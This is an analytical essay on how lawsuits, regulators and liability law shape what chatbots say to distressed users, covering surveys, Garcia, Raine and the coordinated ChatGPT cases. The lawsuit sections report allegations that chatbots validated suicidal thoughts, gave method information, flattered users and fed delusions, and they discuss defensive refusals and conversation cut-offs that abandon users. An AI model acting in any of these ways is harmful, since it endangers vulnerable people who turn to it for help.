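# How Legal Liability Shapes What Chatbots Say in Mental Health Conversations

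## Why people take distress to chatbots and what liability means

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose assistants, which their makers built for many tasks and do not sell as mental health care. Companion chatbots, such as those on Character.AI, are meant to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with the user. People tell both kinds about loneliness, panic and thoughts of suicide. Some of those people have died, and their families have sued the companies, mostly in the United States. Legislators and regulators have since taken action too.

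Legal liability is responsibility under the law for harm, which usually means having to pay for it. Companies change their products to avoid it, but a chatbot reply that protects the company may or may not help a distressed user.

### Who brings distress to a chatbot, and why

In two UK surveys, about a third of respondents had used AI for emotional purposes or for their mental health. The AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that 33% of 2,028 people had used AI models for emotional purposes in the past year. Those purposes included companionship and social interaction as well as support, and only 8% of people used the models this way weekly and 4% daily. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 37% of 2,000 adults aged 16 and over, polled in October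 and November 2025, used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing, including 64% of those aged 25 to 34.

American figures look much lower. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support, and its companion chart, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), shows twice that share among adults under 30. Some of the gap may reflect differences between countries, but the questions also differ, since "wellbeing" covers more than "emotional support". The share also depends on who is counted. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study that included only adults who already use generative AI. Nearly a third of them had sought mental health help from it, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

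Two surveys, largely by the same team, measured how many young Americans turn to chatbots when distressed. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) found that 13.1% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) put a slightly different question to about a thousand people in November 2025 and found 19.2%. The second paper describes this as a rise of almost half in a year, though the first survey took place in February and March 2025, so the interval was shorter. The growth was in occasional use. The share of users who came back at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, so monthly users were about 8.6% of all young people in the first survey and 8.2% in the second. Most of the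 growth was among minors. The published age groups imply that the share of 12-to-17-year-olds who had ever asked a chatbot for such help roughly doubled, from about 8% to about 16%. The samples are small and these calculations are rough.

In the second survey, 63.3% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for this kind of advice had told nobody. For many of them, no parent, friend or doctor can correct a bad reply.

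When Mental Health UK asked users why they took their distress to chatbots, ease of access came first at 41%, well ahead of long waits (24%) and discomfort about talking to friends or family (24%). The usual explanation is a shortage of care, which is also well documented. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites figures showing that fewer than half of people in England with symptoms of a common mental health condition reported getting medication or therapy, and that 157 million Americans live in areas with too few mental health professionals. Some people also use chatbots in place of help they might have had. The charity Mind reported in July 2026 that 60% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health did so instead of more formal support, and in a survey for the counselling body BACP the same month, 46% of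 those aged 16 to 24 had used AI instead of speaking to a real person. But in the later US survey, young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot too.

Two-thirds of the users in the Mental Health UK poll found chatbots beneficial, 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis, and 21% said they had received useful information about managing suicidal thoughts. In the same group, 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide, 11% said chatbots had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, and 9% said chatbot use had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Both the benefits and the harms are users' own accounts of cause and effect, with no comparison group.

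Research on children also leaves cause and effect unclear. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers a survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, of 5,500 schoolchildren aged 9 to 17. Those who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, the foundation's head of research, cautioned that the data cannot show whether the chatbots made things worse or whether children already in distress were more likely to turn to them. Lawyers will argue over the same question in each plaintiff's case.

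Unlike pollsters, the companies can examine the conversations themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimate, that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that this came to 1.2 million people, based on the more than 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, raised the user count to more than 900 million but did not update the percentages. If the 0.15% figure still held, about 1.35 million people a week would be having conversations with indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

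The 0.15% figure is less certain than it looks because rare events are hard to count, as OpenAI acknowledged. If 150 of 100,000 users are truly at risk, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will find about 142 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A slightly stricter or looser detector would change the total a great deal. With so many false alarms, a company that intervenes whenever its detector flags someone will mostly intervene with people who are not suicidal.

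### What a plaintiff has to prove

Negligence is the ordinary route to compensation for carelessness. It has four elements, and a plaintiff who fails on any one of them loses.

1. Duty: the company owed the user a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm.
2. Breach: it did less than a reasonable company would have done in its place.
3. Causation: the breach brought about the harm, and the link is close enough for the law to count it.
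4. Damage: the plaintiff suffered a loss the law compensates, such as injury or a death in the family.

Suppose a man tells an assistant over several weeks that he feels hopeless, and then takes his own life. To hold the company liable, his family would have to show that the maker of a tool for search and homework owed him a duty of care. Whether the company breached that duty would depend largely on what it knew. The family's case is far stronger if the company's own software flagged the conversations and no one acted than if the signs were faint and scattered. Causation may be the hardest element to prove. In Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson expects companies to argue that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently, and expects experts on each side to dispute this case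 by case. Because the family must also show damage, courts see the conversations that ended badly and not the ones that left a user feeling less alone.

Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not show that the company was careless. The defect can be an error in how one particular unit was made, a flaw in the design that all units share, or a missing warning. The last two matter most for chatbots, because everyone using a given version is talking to the same model. For example, a plaintiff might argue that a chatbot has a design defect if it keeps flattering a user and prolonging the conversation after the user has mentioned suicide.

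In principle, a company could take every reasonable precaution and still lose under strict liability. In practice, strict liability is closer to negligence than this suggests. To decide whether a design is defective, US courts often weigh its risks against its benefits and ask whether a safer alternative was feasible, which is much like asking what a reasonable company would have done. Strict liability also requires a "product", so a court must first decide whether a chatbot's generated text counts as one.

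### Lawsuits, attorneys general and regulators

Private plaintiffs sue for compensation after a harm. Joe Pierre, another psychiatrist in the Psychiatric Times interview, said there were at least ten known suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, by the end of 2025. They concerned six adults and four minors, seven of whom had died by suicide. One is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old Californian filed in August 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a court had coordinated several ChatGPT cases into a single California proceeding and that more were coming.

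An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and sues on the public's behalf, often under consumer-protection statutes that forbid unfair or deceptive practices. The state need not prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, and it can obtain penalties and court orders to change the product. Kentucky brought such a case against Character Technologies in January 2026. That June, several states subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into user safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

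Two verdicts from March 2026 involved different kinds of liability. A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to one plaintiff who said Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube to be addictive. In New Mexico, the attorney general won a $375 million penalty against Meta under consumer-protection law. Both cases were about social media platforms, although the Psychiatric Times interview treats them as victories over "Big AI". They suggest how juries respond to claims about harmful design, but they don't establish what a chatbot may say to a suicidal user.

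Under pre-market regulation, a company must satisfy a regulator before it releases a product. The main example is medical-device law, which depends largely on intended use, the purpose a maker gives its product through its claims and design. This gives some weight to statements such as Anthropic's that Claude is not designed as a therapist or as a substitute for clinical care. Other statutes impose continuing duties once a product is in use. California's companion chatbot law, for example, requires referral to crisis services when users express suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide, from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act).

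### Where a company can change the reply

Legal pressure reaches the user only if somebody at the company alters something, and there are several places to do it.

Training is the deepest way a company shapes a chatbot's answers, because it changes the model itself. The company shows the model the kinds of answer it wants and rewards them. Anthropic describes using feedback from real people along with data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character. OpenAI had clinicians write ideal responses to mental health prompts. Training usually works towards written behaviour rules, which OpenAI publishes as its Model Spec. In 2025 the company revised the document to call for closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. Because the rules are public, a plaintiff can quote them against the company.

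A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A company can rewrite it in an afternoon, which is far less work than retraining the model.

Other controls operate outside the model that writes the reply. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a classifier (a smaller model that labels messages) to detect possible suicide or self-harm risk and direct the user to support. Anthropic's detection systems also look for people who want advice on helping someone else, and for some fiction, so a user who sees crisis resources may not be in crisis. OpenAI has routed sensitive conversations to a different model that it considers safer. Account controls can involve other people. OpenAI introduced parental controls with safety notifications to parents in September 2025, and in February 2026 it announced a feature that lets adult users choose a "trusted contact"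 to be alerted.

Newer measures blur these categories. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and can use in a later conversation.

All this makes it hard for outsiders to tell why a reply changed. A researcher who tests a model through the developer interface, with no system prompt, learns about the model's training but may miss everything the consumer app adds.

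### Defensive responses

A defensive response is a reply chosen mainly to lower the company's legal or reputational risk, whether or not it helps the user. In a hypothetical case, someone spends the evening getting help with a cover letter and then writes, "Honestly I don't know why I bother. Everyone would be better off without me."

The chatbot might reply, "I'm sorry you're feeling this way. I can't help with this, but please contact a crisis line or a mental health professional." This reply gives only a crisis referral and ends the conversation before anyone has found out whether the person is in danger.

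Or it might reply: "That sounds like it's about more than the letter. When you say they'd be better off without you, are you thinking about killing yourself? If you might act on it tonight, please call or text 988 now, and I can help you work out what to say. If not, tell me what happened today." This reply still refers the person to 988, the US crisis line, but it also asks directly about suicide and lets them keep talking if they don't want to phone a stranger.

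A crisis referral is not defensive in itself. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites Question, Persuade, Refer, a suicide prevention course in which people with no clinical background learn to ask someone outright whether they are suicidal, encourage them to get help, and put them in touch with a service that can give it. Referral is a proper part of that, and a chatbot that never offered one would be failing people. In the paper's audit of 17 chatbots, 72.6% of first replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts both asked about the user's safety and referred them elsewhere. One of the sample replies that OpenAI published in 2025, to a user terrified that aircraft were stealing their thoughts, also gives the 988 number and then asks what feels most frightening.

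The word "chosen" makes the definition hard to apply because it depends on the company's reasons, which can't be read from the text. A company might use a bare referral on a lawyer's advice, or because a clinician sincerely believes a chatbot should get out of the way. It might also use the warmer reply as a legal precaution, if it expects to be sued for abandoning people. Evidence about motive has to come from elsewhere, such as internal documents or the timing of a change. It is also hard to judge whether a reply helps. Clinicians who rated model responses in these conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

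## What the lawsuits say a chatbot should have done

Every complaint over a chatbot implies some idea of how it should have replied. Some families think the chatbot should have stopped talking. Others think it should have contradicted the user, alerted a parent, or never sounded like a friend. Courts have tested very little of this. Most cases are still at the pleading stage, where a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. Nearly everything the families say about the conversations is therefore still an allegation.

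### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In the May 2025 order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the judge took the facts from her complaint.

Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and up. One character he talked to claimed to be a licensed therapist, but he spent most of his time with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and those conversations became romantic. He grew withdrawn and quit basketball. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder and attributed his problems to social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. He found it five days later and told a character that he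 could come home to her right away. The character urged him to, and he died soon afterwards.

Nothing in that last exchange mentions suicide, and a classifier looking for explicit statements might have missed it. The signs were plainer earlier, when a character allegedly asked him whether he had a plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. But Garcia argued that the defect was the app's imitation of a person, not any one message. Characters stuttered, said "uhm", showed typing dots and often insisted, when asked, that they were real. On her theory, the chatbot should have broken character long before the final evening, or never have played that sort of character.

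Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that strict product liability applies to tangible goods and its chatbot is software (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). Judge Anne Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). A missing age check is easy to classify as a defect in the app, but a character telling a boy it loves him is much harder to classify.

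The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the characters' output. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor assert the rights of the young men it wanted to sell to. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to video games and social media, which have constitutional protection. In her view, it had not explained why words strung together by a language model deserve the same protection.

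Most of the other claims survived too, including those against Google as an alleged component supplier and alleged accomplice. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). Eric Goldman's blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* points out that the ruling settles little, because Conway could not look at any evidence of what Google did to correct the problems its employees had raised in 2021.

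The parties settled in January 2026, before the court reached the merits. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open in the case. That reading is cautious, given that the order contains the words "is a product", but it is defensible because a trial court's ruling at this stage binds no other court.

After the ruling, a Character.AI spokesperson pointed to safety features that included measures to prevent "conversations about self-harm", as Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reported. If a company counts the absence of such conversations as safety, it will count it as a success when a user tries to talk about self-harm and can't.

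### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued over ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant with no romantic persona. According to a summary by the law firm Anderson Kill, they allege that their 16-year-old son used it as an outlet for distress and suicidal thoughts, and that it validated those thoughts and gave him technical information about methods. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists their claims, including defective design and failure to warn (each under both strict liability and negligence), wrongful death and a breach of California's unfair competition law.

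In October 2025 the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened its written rules on self-harm and suicide to keep people talking. According to the family, the company's 2022 guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced this rule with guidance to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not change the subject or end the conversation. In February 2025 it moved suicide from the list of prohibited content to topics that call for care.

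The 2022 rule, as the family describes it, would produce a response much like the bare refusal given to the person with the cover letter. The 2024 rule is close to what suicide prevention trainers teach. A clinician could have argued for the change in good faith, and so could a manager worried about how long users stay. Instructing a model to keep talking with a suicidal user does no obvious harm if the model also refuses, every time, to discuss methods or to agree that death is the answer. The Raines allege that this model did not refuse and that OpenAI had it continue the conversation anyway.

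OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the full chats show ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that dated from several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT, because its terms forbid under-18s from using it without a parent's consent and forbid anyone from bypassing its safeguards.

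The 100 referrals show that a safeguard was working. But they also suggest that the system detected a problem more than 100 times and then continued as before, which helps the family argue that the danger was foreseeable. A referral protects the company best if it comes early and the conversation then changes. If a jury accepts the family's account, it will see a phone number repeated 100 times among other kinds of messages more as a routine than as a precaution.

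The misuse argument also has a weakness, because makers generally have to design for misuse they can foresee. It is very hard to call such use unforeseeable now that OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning. But the company published that estimate in October 2025, six months after Raine died, so his parents must show what it knew earlier.

### The coordinated California cases

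On 6 November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits in addition to the Raines'. They alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes the phrase from the organisations' press release.

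On 3 February 2026, a judge joined these and other suits into one proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported the move, and the Raines opposed it. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) covers twelve cases. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 suits by 1 December 2026.

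The February order paused all challenges to the pleadings until a coordinating judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Microsoft is now also a defendant in the litigation. As of 1 December 2026, Schulman does not appear to have ruled on whether the complaints state a valid claim.

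Five of the eight cases in the original request concern deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Users who survived brought the other three, and they say ChatGPT harmed their mental health. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which gives these ages, adds that four of the eight use negligence per se, a theory under which breaking a statute counts as a failure of reasonable care. The statutes seem to be criminal, since the lawyers' memorandum cites California's provisions on assisting suicide and on involuntary manslaughter.

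The same memorandum lists the features that the lawyers regard as defects: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and round-the-clock availability "capable of supplanting human relationships". Hardly anyone will defend flattering a person in a delusional state, but constant availability is harder to condemn because it is much of the reason people use chatbots. Ease of access was the top reason people gave when Mental Health UK asked them. It is hard to see how OpenAI could remove constant availability and still offer anything to a person who is awake and frightened at three in the morning.

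The lawyers fault ChatGPT both for prolonging conversations and for failing to make use of moments when a user shows ambivalence or insight. These criticisms are in tension, because a chatbot can only notice ambivalence while the conversation is still going.

Individual complaints also allege different failures. Charbel Habib's suit concerns his 15-year-old son Mathias, who died in April 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT posed as a mentor in Stoic philosophy, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, according to The San Francisco Focal. Paul Hebert, who survived, alleges that OpenAI itself did not respond to four suicide notifications in 2025, Tech Observer reports. In the case of Sam Nelson, a student who asked about using illicit drugs, ChatGPT at first declined and told him to seek medical help,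 but became more willing to engage over time, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026).

### When the danger is a delusion

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and that case is now part of the coordinated proceeding. His estate sued separately in federal court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the federal complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg he was not crazy, that he had computer chips implanted in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT eventually convinced him his mother was one of them.

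OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to pause the case until the state court had finished, but he refused on 13 April 2026. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he reasoned that the two cases share facts, but a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about. What it knew about the risk of users harming themselves may differ from what it knew about the risk of them harming others.

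These estates argue that ChatGPT should have disagreed with Soelberg and declined to confirm his beliefs, which is harder to do well than giving out a crisis line number. The messages they complain of are about enemies and implants, so a safeguard that waits for suicidal language might never have triggered. A general rule of warmth would not have helped either, because, on their account, warmth towards the user was how the delusion grew.

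In a related case, a woman known as Jane Doe sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fed his delusions about her. Her complaint, Edelson's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim for negligent entrustment, which is normally used against someone who lends a car to an unfit driver. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The man had recently left a mental health facility. The order was temporary and understandable, since it was meant to protect her, but the court's first response was still to cut off a mentally ill user's access to the chatbot.

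### What the states allege

State attorneys general ask for something different. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California's attorney general sued on 17 November, accusing the company of making deceptive safety claims and of being a public nuisance (KSBY, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*). Kentucky, which sued Character Technologies in January, and Pennsylvania have also brought cases.

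The main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI called its products safe, particularly to parents, when they were not. The examples include failing to discourage suicide, encouraging paranoia and delusions, and giving bad medical and tax advice. A company can respond to such a charge by making the product safer or by promising less. Promising less is far cheaper, and users would see more disclaimers as a result.

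But disclaimers would not address everything in the complaints. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states also treat sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to build dependency, an argument carried over from the states' litigation against Meta. On that theory, the way the chatbot replies is itself unlawful, even with warnings.

### Two tests for a defective design

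California, where most of the private cases are, has two tests for whether a design is defective. Its Supreme Court set them out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978, and a plaintiff can win under either one.

Under the consumer expectations test, a product's design is defective if the product doesn't perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines rely on this test. The plaintiff doesn't have to propose a better design. But a later case, *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), confined the test to products whose minimum safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience. People may not have such everyday expectations of a chatbot that discusses suicide.

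Under the risk-benefit test, jurors decide whether the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. They consider how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer alternative was feasible, what it would have cost, and how it would have affected the product and its users. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers. Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative existed.

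The Raines and Habib both propose that ChatGPT end the conversation. Under the consumer expectations test, the families have a good argument that no ordinary user expects an assistant to help plan a death or to speak well of one, but that doesn't mean ordinary users expect it to end the conversation. A jury could find ChatGPT defective for what it said without deciding whether it should have stopped responding, and OpenAI would then know what had gone wrong but not much about what to do instead.

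The risk-benefit test requires weighing a cut-off's benefits against its risks. There is a real case for a cut-off because it stops the model from saying anything more that is harmful. It also addresses the problem in Nelson's case, since OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A cut-off is clearly feasible, because it is trivial to implement.

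The problem with an automatic cut-off is its effect on everyone else. With the hypothetical detector from earlier, it would end the conversation for about seven people who were not suicidal for each one who was. Some of the seven would merely be annoyed. The suicidal person might open a new chat, go to a different chatbot, or conclude that not even a chatbot would listen. Most young Americans who ask chatbots for this kind of help have told nobody else. California's version of the test lets a company present all of this to the jury, but the jury will be looking at a single conversation in which a cut-off could hardly have made things worse.

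A plaintiff has a much stronger case for a narrower alternative, in which the chatbot refuses to discuss suicide methods or endorse suicide but keeps talking with the user about everything else. Other users would lose almost nothing of value, so the company has few drawbacks to cite against this design. If the facts in *Raine* are as the family alleges, I think this is the version of the claim that should succeed.

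### What the families want courts to order

An injunction can specify what a company must change, which damages do not. The Raines want one that would make OpenAI verify ages, require parental consent for minors, warn about psychological dependency and submit to quarterly audits. They also want the chatbot to refuse questions about suicide methods however they are worded and to end conversations about self-harm or suicide methods automatically, and they want parents alerted when a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

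Most of these measures could be combined with continued support. A chatbot can firmly refuse to discuss methods and still talk with a user about a divorce or a bad night. Ending the conversation, however, directly conflicts with support. Parental alerts are harder to judge. They could bring in the one adult able to help, which may matter more to a 14-year-old in immediate danger than anything the chatbot says. But they could also teach teenagers to hide what they feel, especially those whose parents are part of the problem.

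### What the companies answer

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and therefore not subject to product liability law, according to The San Francisco Focal. The argument is serious because courts have typically viewed software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* points out. But the litigation would continue even if OpenAI won on this point, because the families also plead negligence, which covers services as well as goods. They would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

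Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, looks like a weaker defense. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided, which is why people can rarely sue a social network over another user's post. OpenAI invoked it in *Raine*. But ChatGPT writes its own replies, and the law does not protect a company for content it helped to create. OpenAI could argue that the words derive from users' prompts and other people's training text, but that argument is strained because the reply did not exist until the model produced it. No appellate court appears to have settled the point.

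The First Amendment defence deserves more respect than it got in *Garcia*. Judge Conway found the company's explanation inadequate, but a better one could still succeed. Her order cites a 1989 Kentucky decision that protected the game Dungeons & Dragons when a mother sued after her son's suicide. Courts have long been reluctant to hold publishers liable for what a vulnerable reader does, partly because everyone else would lose the book. A chatbot differs in that it answers one person, and its maker may have been able to see that this person was at risk. Even so, many readers would lose something of value if companies were liable for any frank conversation about death.

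All three defences are strongest when a family sues over ChatGPT's words, and weaker when the complaint is about a missing age check, parental alert or cut-off. Lawyers therefore have good reason to blame a harmful conversation on a missing feature, which may partly explain why the complaints contain so many requests for controls around the conversation and so few descriptions of a good reply.

Causation is a separate problem because courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain between a defendant's carelessness and the death. But in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court allowed liability where negligence had produced a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to die. The court was even more favorable to plaintiffs where the defendant had intended to cause serious distress. Families therefore have some legal reason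 to allege that a chatbot caused the mental illness as well as the suicide. Zane Shamblin's parents allege this about ChatGPT and their 23-year-old son, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Their allegation counters the argument that the illness came first. OpenAI makes a similar argument in *Raine*, replying that the risk factors were years old. Old risk factors don't rule out causation, though, because a person can live with them for years, and the jury has to decide what changed.

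Finally, a company can argue that the user was partly at fault. In California, jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault, and the award falls by the victim's share. A family with a loss of $1 million would receive $700,000 if the jury found the person who died 30% at fault. A few states still bar a negligence claim if the victim was at fault to any degree.

An experiment from November 2026 suggests how jurors might divide the blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to split the fault for two accidents each, from a set of four, among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it and the AI system. About 36% of them put part of the blame on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked for a new split. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user, rather than the company, in 27% to 73% of the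 cases where people had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts.

In a suicide case the victim and the user are the same person, so shifting blame to either would reduce the family's award. But the experiment did not closely resemble a suicide case. Its scenarios were a kidnapping scam, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. Participants worked alone online, without lawyers or other jurors to argue with, and jurors may feel very differently about assigning a percentage of the blame to a dead 16-year-old. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals, while being more suspicious of injured people.

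### The new European rules

The European Union has settled by legislation some questions that American courts are still deciding. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on a remote server. OpenAI's argument that its chatbot is a service rather than a product would therefore be unlikely to succeed there.

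The directive also covers medically recognised psychological injury. A user who had a psychotic episode could claim if the other conditions were met, but one who had only become lonelier or more dependent probably could not. Claimants still have to prove defect, damage and causation, but courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it fails to. They can also presume defect or causation where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These rules could matter more than the definition of a product to a family trying to show why a model said what it said. The directive does not apply in the United Kingdom, which keeps its Consumer Protection Act of 1987, a law Parliament wrote with physical goods in mind.

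Conway's distinction between an app and the ideas within it also arises in European law. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so nobody can bring a product claim over the contents of an e-book. A chatbot's reply is information, but it is also the output of an AI system, and the directive covers AI systems. When a reply causes harm, national courts will have to decide whether to treat it as information or as the output of a product.

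## The duty to act when a user appears to be at risk

Some claims against OpenAI are about what the company failed to do. Charbel Habib complains that nobody alerted emergency services about his son, and Paul Hebert complains that OpenAI ignored his suicide notifications. American law usually treats inaction far more leniently than careless action, so these plaintiffs must first show that the company had a duty to help the user.

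### Why there is usually no duty to rescue

Someone who walks past a drowning stranger generally has no legal duty to help, even if throwing a rope would be easy. Courts distinguish misfeasance, which is making a person's situation worse, from nonfeasance, which is failing to make it better. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California called this rule "morally questionable" but said it survives because it is hard to set a standard of unselfishness or to know whom to blame when fifty people could have helped and none did.

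English law starts from the same rule. France and Germany make it a crime in some circumstances to withhold help from a person in danger, but lawmakers wrote those offences with human bystanders in mind.

American courts recognise several exceptions. A defendant may owe a duty because it has a special relationship with someone, as a hospital does with a patient. It may also owe one because its own conduct created the danger, or because it undertook to protect someone and did so carelessly.

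The rule about rescue may not matter much if a family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a suicide, because encouragement is an act. It matters most when the chatbot's replies were harmless. Suppose a man gets correct help with his tax return and mentions in passing that he won't be around to file the next one. Whether the company had a duty to act on that remark depends on the exceptions to the rule.

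### Therapists and threatened third parties

Tatiana Tarasoff's parents alleged that Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman, whom he didn't name but who was easy to identify as Tatiana. The psychologist asked the campus police to help have him confined. Officers detained Poddar but let him go because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then asked the police to return the psychologist's letter, ordered staff to destroy the therapy notes and stopped any further attempt to confine Poddar. Nobody warned the family, and Poddar killed Tatiana that October.

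The Supreme Court of California held that her parents could sue the therapists. A therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. Depending on the case, reasonable care could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step, so the duty is broader than its common name, the "duty to warn."

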